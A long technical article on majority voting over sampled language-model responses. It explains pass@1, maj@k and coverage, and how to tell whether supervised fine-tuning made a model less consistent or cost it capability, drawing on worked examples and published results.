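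When there are only two possible answers, the correct one leads only if p is above one half. This case is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about groups deciding by majority. With p = 0.6, three votes are right if all three are correct or exactly two are:

maj@3 = 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

The same calculation for five votes gives

maj@5 = 0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.683.

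So on a yes-or-no question where the model is right 60% of the time, four extra responses add only about eight points.

Voting accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples on some problems but not on all, as problem B shows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists as a general property of voting that accuracy "improves monotonically" with more samples. Its explanation of why voting works is more careful, stating that the correct answer can still win the vote at p = 0.3 if the wrong answers are diverse.

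Average accuracy can also rise at first and then fall as votes are added. Take a benchmark of two-answer questions, with p = 0.9 on half of them and p = 0.4 on the other half. Accuracy is 0.650 with single responses, 0.662 with three votes, 0.654 with five and about 0.51 with 101. The early gain comes from the easy questions, where accuracy soon approaches 1, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) finds that, for two-answer questions, some mixes of difficulty make accuracy change direction infinitely many times. A gain from three votes therefore doesn't guarantee a larger one from thirty.

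### Three meanings of "mode"

"The model's most likely output" could mean the greedy output, which takes the most probable token at each step; the single most probable full text; or the modal answer, which has the highest total probability across all the texts that end in it. Of these, a majority vote approaches only the modal answer.

All three can differ on the same problem. Here is an invented version of the egg problem in which each response consists of two steps:

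| First step | Second step | Answer | Probability of the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the breakfast eggs (0.6) | Forget the baking eggs (0.4) | $26 | 0.24 |
| Subtract the breakfast eggs (0.6) | Subtract the baking eggs (0.3) | $18 | 0.18 |
| Subtract the breakfast eggs (0.6) | Subtract the baking eggs, in other words (0.3) | $18 | 0.18 |
| Add up the eggs she uses (0.4) | Price those seven eggs (0.7) | $14 | 0.28 |
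| Add up the eggs she uses (0.4) | Subtract them from 16 (0.3) | $18 | 0.12 |

Greedy decoding starts with the breakfast eggs, leaves out the baking eggs and answers $26. The most probable full text ends in $14. The correct answer is $18, and the three texts that end in it have a combined probability of 0.48, so a majority vote over enough samples returns $18.

In practice, sampling almost never produces a model's most probable full response. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives an example in which the likeliest word has a probability of 0.45 at every step. The chance of drawing the likeliest word twenty times in a row is 0.45²⁰, or about one in 8.6 million. Half the responses may still give the same answer, even though a tester will almost never see the same long text twice.

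Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, argue that some sampling methods wrongly favor the most likely full text over the most likely answer. Power sampling raises the probability of every full text to some power and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favors texts that were already likely. In the egg example, using the third power would give $14 a probability of about 0.45 and cut $18 to 0.27. Raising the total probability of each answer to the third power instead would give $18 about 0.76. Their method approximates this second calculation. It did much better than power sampling on math and code, and came close to ordinary voting on math.

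The most frequent answer also depends on temperature. In the egg example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raises the share of responses answering $26 to 45% and reduces the share answering $18 to 36%, so majority voting would then choose the wrong answer, $26. As the temperature approaches zero, every response becomes the greedy one, so voting makes no difference.

Dufour and colleagues compared greedy decoding with voting at different temperatures. On MATH-500, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 63.3% with greedy decoding and 77.7% with a vote over 50 responses at temperature 0.7. Choosing the best temperature for each task would have added at most 4.0 points for this model but up to 16.9 points for weaker ones. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got its best voting score at a temperature of only 0.12.

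### How much voting recovers in practice

Several recent tests compare the vote with the share of problems for which the correct answer appeared at least once:

| Models and problems | Samples per problem | Single response | Vote | Correct answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
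| Six reasoning models on AIME 2024 and 2025 | 32 | 60.7% | 75.0% | 83.1% |
| Three reasoning models on five recent contests | 16 | – | 78.4% | 87.7% |

The two Llama results are from Bay and Yearick, who reanalyzed samples that others had published. The AIME figures are from Park and colleagues, and the figures for the five contests are from Ma and Zhang. In the three tests with a single-response score, voting produced between 30% and 64% of the improvement that a perfect checker would have. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because lucky guesses add more to coverage at 10,000 samples than at 32.

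The small Llama model had a success rate above one half on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems, yet voting solved 45%. So on more than half of the problems that voting solved, the model was wrong at least half the time, but the correct answer still won because the wrong answers were scattered. Most of the improvement from voting came within about the first 64 samples.

Ma and Zhang examined failed votes using 150 competition questions. The correct answer was among the 16 responses in 43% of these failures (confidence interval 32% to 56%). In the remaining 57%, no method of choosing among the responses could have helped.

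They then drew eight more responses and replaced the original answer if enough of the new ones agreed on a different one. When the new responses came from the same model in the same way, they rarely changed the result, as one would expect if the first vote had already found the modal answer. On questions where the first vote was wrong, the new responses usually didn't agree on any one answer. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. Requiring at least six of the eight programs to agree corrected 2.59 answers per 100 cases and made no correct answers wrong. The same model can have a different modal answer when it solves a problem by writing code.

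Another approach is to drop some of the votes. Park and colleagues stopped the responses that most often used words such as "Wait" and "Actually". This mainly saves computation and rarely corrects the majority answer. Across 3,600 combinations of model and problem, it changed 12 majority answers from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. On one problem from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, it changed the most frequent answer among 32 responses from a DeepSeek model from 2 to 9, which was correct.

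Voting can also lower accuracy, and Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) report an apparently large drop in *Beyond the Answer Key*. They had models judge worked solutions to linear equations, including whether the final answer was correct. Some solutions were altered to take an unusual route, for example by doubling both sides of the equation halfway through. On these, GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer correctly 76.3% of the time with greedy decoding, but only 32.0% of the time with a vote over seven responses at temperature 0.3. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning showed similar drops. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting helps when errors are random, but reinforces errors when a model consistently applies the wrong rule.

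The conclusion agrees with the theorem, but voting alone can't have caused a drop this large. The question has only two answers, yes and no. If single responses at temperature 0.3 had been right 76.3% of the time, a seven-way vote would have scored at least 70%, however the errors were distributed over the problems. Since the vote scored 32%, single responses at that temperature can have been right at most about 46% of the time. At least 30 of the 44 lost points must therefore come from the switch from greedy decoding to sampling, or from some other difference between the two tests.

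A less dramatic result in the same paper is better evidence. After SFT, Phi-4-Reasoning accepted almost every final answer it was given. On ordinary solutions with a wrong final answer, it detected the error in 4.7% of cases with greedy decoding and in none with majority voting. The theorem predicts this result for a model whose most probable judgment is wrong on nearly all such problems.

### Voting on programs and open-ended answers

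Voting by exact match works poorly for programs, since two correct ones seldom match, and for proofs, which may reach the same theorem through different lemmas. If every text counts as a separate answer, each gets one vote. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore don't use voting for code in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*. They score programs with unit tests where they can, and otherwise ask a language model to choose the best one. For olympiad problems where the reasoning also counts, they select the final answer by vote and then have the model choose among the solutions that reached it.

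An advantage of programs is that we can run them and compare their outputs. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) studies functional majority voting, which runs every sampled program on the same test inputs and discards any that crash or take too long. For each input, each remaining program gets one point for every other remaining program that produces the same output. The method selects the program with the most points overall. It needs test inputs but not the correct outputs.

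Giving points for partial agreement matters because programs often differ only on unusual inputs. Suppose the correct outputs for three inputs are 2, 5 and 0, and four programs produce the following:

| Program | Outputs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5, 0 | 4 |
| B | 2, 5, 1 | 3 |
| C | 2, 4, 0 | 3 |
| D | 7, 7, 7 | 0 |

No two programs agree on all three outputs, so an exact vote would be a four-way tie. Program A wins under functional voting with four points because it shares two outputs with B and two with C. If B and C had made the same mistake on the same input, they would have agreed on all three outputs, and each would have beaten A by five points to four.

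Launer and colleagues tested functional voting on LiveCodeBench v6 with 64 programs per problem. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 30.8% of the problems with a single program on average and 41.2% with voting. At least one of the 64 programs was correct on 48.9% of the problems, so voting achieved a little over half of the possible gain. The researchers used the benchmark's own test inputs, and model-written inputs might not expose the same differences between programs.

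Semantic voting compares responses by meaning instead of behavior. It converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and picks the response most similar on average to the others. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it raised accuracy on the same benchmark from 37.7% to 48.1%. GenCluster, which groups programs by their outputs and uses a language model to judge the groups against each other, reached 52.7%. Functional voting did about as well as GenCluster or better, without the extra calls to a language model.

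Universal self-consistency uses a language model to combine responses that can't be run, such as essays and proofs. Arzhantsev and colleagues' method samples several chains of reasoning, then writes a single answer by choosing tokens that are probable after all of them, so it doesn't need to compare finished answers. It did better on code than the other methods they tested.

All of these methods work only if the model's errors vary more than its correct answers. Launer and colleagues found that their models often agreed on incorrect programs, which also limited the gains from further training with the votes as a reward.

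## Telling inconsistency from lost capability

If pass@1 falls after SFT and a majority vote brings the score back, it is tempting to conclude that the model is as capable as before and only answers less reliably. Kontonis and colleagues reasoned much like this about their summarizing model. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Pass@1 fell.
2. Maj@k did not fall.
3. So the correct answer is still the most frequent one on about as many problems as before.
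4. So the model has become less consistent but has not lost capability.

Either score can be misleading, sometimes just because response length was limited. Even when both scores are accurate, the conclusion also requires measuring coverage.

### Three models that score 42%

Take a benchmark of 100 problems. Before SFT, a model has a success rate of 0.9 on 70 of them and never solves the other 30, so its pass@1 is 63%. Three developers fine-tune it in different ways, and each ends up with a pass@1 of 42%:

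- Model A can still solve all 70 problems, but its success rate on each is 0.6. Its wrong answers are all different.
- Model B solves 42 of the 70 every time and the other 28 never.
- Model C still has a success rate of 0.9 on 28 of the 70. On the other 42 it is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the remaining 60%.

| | pass@1 | maj@3 | maj@k, large k | pass@k, large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
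| Before SFT | 63% | 69% | 70% | 70% |
| Model A | 42% | 52% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Model C | 42% | 42% | 28% | 70% |

(For maj@3, the original model's errors never coincide, and Model C has only one wrong answer per problem.)

A vote over many samples distinguishes A from B. Model A returns to 70%, so the argument's conclusion is correct for A. Model B stays at 42% because it can no longer solve 28 of the problems.

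Model C also fails the voting test. It ends up below its own pass@1 because a wrong answer is the most common one on 42 problems. A developer who takes a failed vote as proof of lost capability would group C with B. Only the coverage column shows that C still produces the correct answer to all 70 problems. With three votes, B and C have identical scores. C gains about two points on its 28 easy problems and loses the same amount on the other 42.

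Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example close to the first two rows. One model is right 90% of the time on every question and another 60%, and voting takes both to 100%. He warns that a large gain in average accuracy may be no more than voting alone would have achieved. Voting can reverse a fall after SFT just as easily. But a real model may behave like A on some problems and like B or C on others, so a tester needs the results for each problem as well as the totals.

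### Did pass@1 really fall?

Scores on a small benchmark vary a lot by chance. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model ten times on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, which is more than the 3.3 points a single problem is worth. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Several published gains from RL on that model were no longer significant when they repeated the tests this way.

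Kontonis and colleagues sampled 64 responses per problem, which is enough to establish their main result on the 30 problems they used. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is at most about 1.6 points, and the summarizing model's score dropped by 9.5 points. The 2.1-point drop after ordinary SFT could be due to chance. The larger drop over eleven competitions is better evidence that ordinary SFT did some harm.

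A real fall in pass@1 can also have little to do with the model's mathematics. Suppose a fourth developer's model, D, now writes longer responses to the 70 problems, and a third of them hit the length limit before giving an answer. The responses that finish are still right 90% of the time. The grader marks the unfinished ones wrong, so the success rate on these problems is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 and pass@1 is 42%. If the tester discards responses without an answer before voting, the correct answer gets 90% of the remaining votes, and the vote score and coverage are both 70%. On these measures D looks just like A, although its answers are as consistent as they were before SFT. A higher length limit would restore its score.

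Testers often throw out responses that were cut off at the length limit. In *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, a response counts in the vote only if its final answer is in a box and contains a digit. This rule is reasonable for choosing an answer, but a diagnosis also needs the share of each model's responses that the rule excludes. Rerunning the test with a higher limit is better than calculating pass@1 from the finished responses alone. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses are more often wrong, even when they end well before the limit, so the responses that were cut off would probably have done worse than the rest.

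Answer extraction causes similar problems, particularly when SFT has taught the model a new format. A parser written for the old format may miss correct answers in the new one. Verma warns that a parser lenient enough to accept the last number in a response gives credit for numbers never meant as answers. He also describes a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 16.7 points higher than its untrained version with greedy decoding, but 23.6 points lower once he turned on the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.

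### A temperature that suits only one of the models

When two models are tested at the same temperature, the setting may suit one better than the other. In *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B on competition mathematics. Voting worked best at the lowest temperatures for the pretrained model, at higher temperatures for the instruction-tuned one, and at the highest for the one fine-tuned on mathematics. Based on a wider set of models, they suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task. Testing both models at 0.6 could therefore understate how much voting can help the fine-tuned one.

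SFT doesn't always have this effect. Du and colleagues explain the pattern by how concentrated a model's token probabilities are on the task, and find that more concentrated models tolerate higher temperatures. Wang notes that distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, tend to have less concentrated answers than other models of the same accuracy. For such a model, the temperature used before fine-tuning may be too high, and lowering it could recover some of the lost pass@1 without voting.

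Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature affects the success rate on individual questions, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate either starts at 1 at temperature zero and falls as the temperature rises, or starts at 0, rises to a single peak and then falls. Many easy questions follow the second curve and peak at a temperature just above zero, so a little randomness is enough to steer the model away from a wrong greedy answer.

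At temperature zero, every model looks like Model B, so a test at a very low temperature can make an inconsistent model look as though it has lost capability. *CarBoN* (2025) shows how temperature affects voting for a small Llama model on MATH-500, using temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6. Extra votes added little at low temperatures, and accuracy dropped sharply at 1.6.

Coverage also depends on temperature. Orly and colleagues found that harder questions have a narrower range of temperatures at which the success rate is at least half its peak, and that fewer of them share such a temperature. A model that seems to have lost the ability to solve a problem at temperature 0.6 may still solve it at 1.0.

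Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points, and they advise tuning it separately for each model. The tuning should use different problems from the final test. Otherwise the tester picks the highest of several noisy scores, which may be high partly by chance, and a model tried at more settings gets an advantage.

### Did the vote hold?

Kontonis and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model's three-way vote with the original model's pass@1. Such a comparison can miss lost capability. If SFT made six of the 70 problems unsolvable and lowered the success rate on the other 64 to about 0.66, pass@1 would again be 42%, and a large vote would score 64%. Voting would seem to have restored everything, because 64% is above the original's pass@1 of 63%, but the score would still be six points below the original's own vote of 70% because of the six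 lost problems.

*Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026), which describes a method for training a model with itself as the teacher, properly compares majority votes before training with majority votes after it. Averaged over four models, maj@3 rose from 59.8% to 61.3%. The gain for the Qwen3.5 model was smaller than its single-response scores suggested, because that model already did well in a vote before training. Comparing votes after training with single responses before it would have hidden this.

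Too few votes cause the opposite error. Model A reaches only 52% with three votes, compared with 69% for the original. A tester who stopped there would conclude that much of the loss was permanent, though more votes recover all of it.

There is also the question of how large a fall in maj@k the test could have detected. With enough samples, each model's vote is simply right or wrong on each problem, and only the problems where the two models differ carry information. If SFT made no difference on average, each of these would be equally likely to favor either model, like a coin toss. When a problems change from right to wrong and b from wrong to right, the sign test uses

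z = (a − b) / √(a + b),

where a z beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. For small counts it is better to work out the coin tosses exactly. Five losses and no gains have a two-sided probability of 1/16, or 6%, and six losses 3%. On a 30-problem test, SFT could therefore cost the model five problems, or 17 points of maj@k, without producing a significant result at the usual 5% level. "The vote did not fall" is weak evidence on a test of that size if the claim is about competition problems in general.

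### What a steady vote leaves out

If majority-vote accuracy stayed the same on a fair comparison with enough samples, the correct answer would still lead on as many problems as before, though not necessarily the same ones. Model A could have lost ten of its 70 problems and gained ten of the other 30 without changing any number in its row of the table.

Ma and Zhang had the same difficulty in judging methods that overrule a majority vote, so they count rescues, where a wrong answer becomes right, separately from regressions, where a right answer becomes wrong. The same counts work equally well for comparing a model before and after SFT. Both can be large even when accuracy hardly changes. On one subset of questions in *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself*, Llama-3.1-8B in its role as teacher changed 26% of its initial answers from wrong to right and 27% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell only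 from 27% to 26%.

A steady maj@k also doesn't show whether SFT removed correct answers that were too rare to win the vote. Suppose the original model could solve ten of its 30 "unsolvable" problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 would be 63.5% and its maj@k still 70%. If SFT removed those rare solutions, maj@k would stay the same, but coverage at large k would fall from 80% to 70%. Step 4 of the argument would then be wrong even though the first three steps were right.

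Liang and colleagues give all three scores for several versions of Qwen3-4B, and two of the versions differ in just this way. One is the ordinary model in its thinking mode. The other runs without that mode but has gone through RL with a sampling method that encourages variety. On the 2025 AIME they scored:

| Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | maj@16 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After RL with varied sampling | 41.7% | 55.1% | 71.9% |
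| Thinking mode, no further training | 42.1% | 54.0% | 62.3% |
| Without thinking mode or further training | 21.5% | 24.8% | 48.0% |

The top two models differ in coverage by 9.6 points, even though they look equally capable by pass@1 and the vote. That difference is about three problems out of 30, so a larger test would have to confirm it. The model in the bottom row partly resembles Model C. Its coverage is more than twice its pass@1, but a vote adds only 3.3 points, so on many of the problems it sometimes solves, the correct answer isn't its most frequent one.

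### Agreement between samples, between versions of a problem, and with the truth

In the argument, "consistency" means that repeated samples of one prompt tend to give the same answer, whether or not it is correct. If further training raised the frequency of Model C's most common wrong answers from 60% to 95%, the model would become more consistent and its pass@1 would fall further.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) describes a similar case. The researchers drew the same figures in different ways without changing their meaning, asked a model about each drawing, and trained the model on its own majority answers. On kinds of figure not in the training data, accuracy on a single drawing fell in all five runs, by 8.4 to 18.8 points. When the majority answer was already wrong, training tended to reinforce it.

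A model can also give the same answer each time it is sampled on a problem, yet solve only some versions of that problem. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, tested this with 1,121 grade-school math problems and 6,701 versions of them with different numbers. If success depends only on understanding the method, a model should solve every version of a problem or none. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on solutions written as short Python programs and tested it with greedy decoding, so repeated samples of one prompt would have been identical.

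The number of problems on which the model solved the original but missed at least one version fell from 431 before fine-tuning to about 212 afterwards. The number on which it missed the original but solved at least one version fell from 167 to 87. The model had become more consistent across versions of the same problem. Zhou and colleagues read 20 of the consistent failures and found that the model sometimes made the same error on every version.

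The result was described as "consistency without correctness", which is true of one measure. The gap between accuracy on the original problems and on the new versions barely moved, from 14.4 to 13.7 points. But accuracy rose by about five points on both, so in this case the model became more consistent and more often correct. The gains didn't carry over to a different set of problems or to solutions in ordinary prose. Around 8% of the new versions also had a wrong reference answer, so even a model that solved every problem correctly would look inconsistent.

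These results matter to a developer whose model has a lower pass@1 because a vote measures only agreement between samples of one prompt. If SFT has made the model sensitive to wording, all the samples of an awkwardly worded problem can share the same error, and the vote fails as it does for Model B. A tester can check for this by rewording the problems the model seems to have lost the ability to solve. If the model solves them in another form, it has kept the ability but can apply it to fewer wordings.

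Voting is also a poor test for agents, which take many steps to reach an answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that a vote over three runs added at most two points, because an early wrong action tended to lead different runs to the same wrong answer. Agreement was still informative, since accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models when the agents answered only if all three runs agreed. However, this left roughly 40% of the questions unanswered. If SFT lowers an agent's pass@1, a vote will probably not restore the score even if the agent can still do the task, so coverage is needed to tell whether it can.

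### What to measure, and in what order

The tester first checks answer extraction, because this needs no new samples and a mistake there would distort all later results. The tester counts each model's responses with no extracted answer, reads some of the responses marked wrong, and raises the length limit if many were cut off. The tester should then run both models with the same test script on the same machines, using each model's own prompt format. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw one model's AIME score vary by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

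The number of samples and the number of problems affect the error differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems as a random draw from a larger pool. With n problems and K responses to each, the variance of the average score is

(V + S/K) / n,

where V is the variance of the success rates between problems and S is the average variance of a single response. More responses reduce only the second term. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. Two responses per problem instead of one then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

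Lowering the temperature does not solve this problem. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions with evenly spread success rates, setting the temperature to zero turns every rate into 0 or 1. This removes the randomness of single responses but triples V, and only more questions can make up for that increase.

Since both models answer the same problems, the tester should subtract their success rates problem by problem and calculate the standard error from the differences. This removes much of the noise that comes from some problems being harder than others. For Model A, the success rate falls by 0.3 on 70 problems and stays the same on 30. The average fall is 21 points, with a standard error of 1.4 points if there are many responses per problem. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give 5.0 points. The standard error is 4.3 points for B and 2.5 for C because their losses are concentrated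 on fewer problems. The differences also show whether SFT did a little harm on every problem or a lot of harm on a few.

Wang measured how much these steps help on real models. On HumanEval, the 164 programming problems from the Codex paper, a tester who takes one response per problem and ignores the pairing can distinguish two models at the 5% level only if their scores differ by at least 11 points. If the tester uses the pairing and averages over many responses, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

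He also found that the list of differences can be misleading when there are only a few responses per problem. Two models with identical success rates will seem to differ on many problems, and adding problems doesn't fix this. When he used five responses per problem on MATH-500 without correcting for the error, his estimate of how much the models' success rates really differed from problem to problem was off by about 70%.

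Miller uses his formula to estimate the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. With 198 questions, evenly spread success rates and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, that difference is 13.2 points with one response per question and 7.5 with ten. Under the same assumptions, it is about 17 points for 30 problems, even with 64 responses each, because there are so few problems. A model's results before and after SFT will usually be more closely correlated than those of two unrelated models, and at a correlation of 0.9 the detectable difference for the 30 problems falls to just under 8 points. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference at a correlation of 0.5 takes about 1,000 questions, even without any noise from sampling.

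Once pass@1 has clearly fallen, a temperature sweep on separate problems shows whether a different setting restores it. If it doesn't, the tester draws a large set of responses from each model, both at a shared temperature and at that model's best temperature. The same responses can be reused to measure accuracy at every vote size. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* estimates the accuracy of small votes by repeatedly picking a few runs at random from a larger stored set. This requires no new runs and shows whether accuracy is still improving as the vote size grows.

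Coverage comes last because it needs the most samples and a single lucky response can change the result. Verma compared Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of RL on 30 math problems, and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 problems solved to 19. One problem with an unchanged success rate of 1% would produce such a fall in about a quarter of before-and-after comparisons. Verma took the result, together with a rise in pass@1, as a strong enough signal to cancel a longer run, but noted that 30 problems don't give a tight confidence interval.

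Sampling more answers to the disputed problem from both models would help. If the original model also keeps failing, its earlier success was probably luck, and training may not have removed any capability.

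## Why supervised fine-tuning can lower single-sample accuracy

Models that lose the same amount of pass@1 during SFT can need different repairs. One may only need more training, another a lower learning rate, and a third a few examples in its old style of reasoning. The possible causes also lead to different predictions about voting and coverage, though researchers have measured the drop in pass@1 far more often than they have tested those predictions.

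### Reasoning in another model's style

Developers often fine-tune a model on another model's responses, as Kontonis and colleagues did. In a May 2026 study, researchers found that extra samples only partly close the gap after such training, and they also tried to find out why the training does harm.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned "student" models on the answers that "teacher" models gave to Alpaca, a set of general chat prompts. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. They then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores mostly held up on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the models answered with a single token. On MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, some students did much worse, depending on the pairing of student and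 teacher. Accuracy fell more on harder MATH-500 problems than on easy ones. Alpaca contains a few simple math problems, but removing them made no difference.

Imitating weaker teachers does not fully explain the drop in accuracy, because Qwen models also got worse after training on responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are. A line fitted to each student's drop against the difference in ability between teacher and student predicted a substantial drop even for teachers no weaker than the student. Weaker teachers did tend to cause larger drops, but most of that trend came from the Llama models, and without them the correlation was only 0.389.

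The damage was only weakly related to the perplexity of the teacher's text, which measures how improbable the text was to the student. This counts against the possibility that learning such improbable text disrupted the student's other abilities. For example, lists of three-digit numbers from the teacher had a higher perplexity than its chat responses, but training on them did much less harm.

The researchers also tested whether SFT had in effect added noise to the weights, which should make a model worse in every context. They trained a student on an even mix of examples labeled mode A and mode B, with the mode B examples in the teacher's style. After training, the student did worse than before when the prompt specified mode B, but just as well in mode A.

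The researchers concluded that the students were reasoning in an unfamiliar style and were bad at it. Qwen models, for example, normally lay out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but stopped after training on responses from Llama-3.1-8B. The best evidence is that the damage was easy to undo. Fine-tuning a student on a small number of chat responses it had written before the off-model training usually restored its math scores quickly, although those responses had nothing to do with the benchmarks and so could hardly have taught it mathematics.

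Other results support this explanation. A damaged Qwen student improved when given the opening of a solution by the original Qwen model, and it improved much faster than Llama models given the same openings, so the benefit came from more than the mathematics in them. Qwen3 models that can reason at length before answering lost less accuracy when the training covered only their answers and not their reasoning. Training a model on its own responses, written in the style of a pirate, did little or no harm except on IFEval, so an unusual style isn't enough to cause the problem.

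LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, which could have made the damage look easier to repair than it usually is. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with all weights trainable. A Qwen student again recovered all its performance, but Llama-3.3-70B recovered only part of it.

If the cause is style, a student can still solve the problems but makes more mistakes along the way. Coverage should stay close to the original model's, and voting should help as long as the mistakes lead to different wrong answers. The researchers didn't test voting, but they tested coverage by giving a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model up to 64 tries at each olympiad problem before and after training on the Llama responses. The gap in coverage narrowed as the number of tries grew but remained at 64.

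A gap that remains at 64 tries doesn't prove that the student lost the ability to solve some of the problems, because the gap could also come from problems that it now solves less often. For example, if its success rate on a hard problem fell from 5% to 1%, its pass@64 on that problem would fall from 96% to 47%, and it would take several hundred tries to close most of that gap.

The researchers also tried to repair the students with GRPO on olympiad problems. Some students recovered and others didn't, and the researchers thought better settings would probably have helped more. A small amount of a student's own chat data was usually enough to restore its scores, so a failed RL run is weak evidence that the student has lost a capability.

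### Small errors in long solutions

MMLU answers take one token, while an olympiad solution may take dozens of steps. This alone could explain why the same training hardly affected one and badly damaged the other. If a solution has n steps, each correct with probability q, and any error makes the final answer wrong, the success rate is

p = qⁿ.

On a 50-step problem, reducing per-step accuracy from 99% to 98% lowers pass@1 from about 61% to 36%.

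Errors of this kind should barely reduce coverage. At a success rate of 36%, ten samples include at least one correct answer 99% of the time. Voting should also work, because errors at different steps usually lead to different answers. The earlier Model A behaves this way, with a lower success rate and scattered errors. But if SFT has taught the model one particular mistake, many samples may contain it, and their shared wrong answer can win the vote.

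Pass@1 can also fall because solutions have more steps, even if each step is as reliable as before. At 99% accuracy per step, a solution with 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. The extra steps can offset this loss if the model uses them to check its work. If it catches and corrects half its errors, the effective accuracy per step is 99.5%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises to 61%.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, found that small models often learn to write longer solutions without becoming more accurate. They fine-tuned nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on sets of 8,000 to 220,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 examples, Gemma-3-1B had only about a quarter of its original accuracy on three math benchmarks, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%.

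The responses also became much longer. In the Qwen models, the share of responses containing reflection, such as rechecking a step, rose from under 5% to about 75% after 8,000 examples. In the two model sizes Luo and colleagues examined most closely, responses with reflection were around 2,000 tokens longer than those without. The models had quickly learned to imitate R1's style, but they weren't yet using reflection to find their mistakes.

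To test whether errors were accumulating, Luo and colleagues used arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations, which require no special knowledge or choice of method. After fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30%, while its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. In one response, a smaller model restated the same equations several times and kept making similar arithmetic mistakes.

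These results fit the idea that errors accumulate, but Luo and colleagues didn't vary response length separately from training. Some of the longest responses may also have hit the test's limit of 16,384 tokens. If a model makes similar mistakes across samples as well as within one response, voting will help less than the simple arithmetic predicts.

The formula's assumption of a constant error rate is also too optimistic. Under that assumption, the logarithm of accuracy should fall in a straight line as outputs get longer. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long step-by-step outputs, tests this prediction by fitting lines to results at about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. At greater lengths, most models did worse than the lines predicted. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro on two tasks. If errors become more frequent as a response goes on, training that doubles a model's response length can lower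 accuracy by more than qⁿ suggests.

SFT can make individual steps less reliable even if every training example is correct. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the token probabilities that different versions of SFT train toward. Ordinary SFT trains the model to reproduce the frequencies in the training data. Suppose that at some point in a solution the original model chooses one continuation 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while the training examples use them 60% and 40% of the time. Perfect SFT would move the model to 60% and 40%. Both continuations may be mathematically sound, but if the model is better at finishing solutions that use the first, its pass@1 will fall.

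Some newer methods give more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. If the weights come from a frozen copy of the original model, the target is proportional to the product of that model's probabilities and the data's, which here gives about 93 to 7. If they come from the model as it changes during training, the most common token in the data can in theory end up with all the probability. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary SFT left token probabilities much flatter than this second method did. Flatter probabilities make samples vary more, which can make a model less consistent even when it can still solve the problem.

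### Stopping in an early dip

In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, most of the models recovered when trained on more examples. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original accuracy with 16,000 examples and reached 66% with 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to slightly exceed its original accuracy. The two weakest models were still below theirs after training on 220,000 examples. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, compared with 14% before SFT, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, compared with 24%. As the larger models improved, their responses also became shorter.

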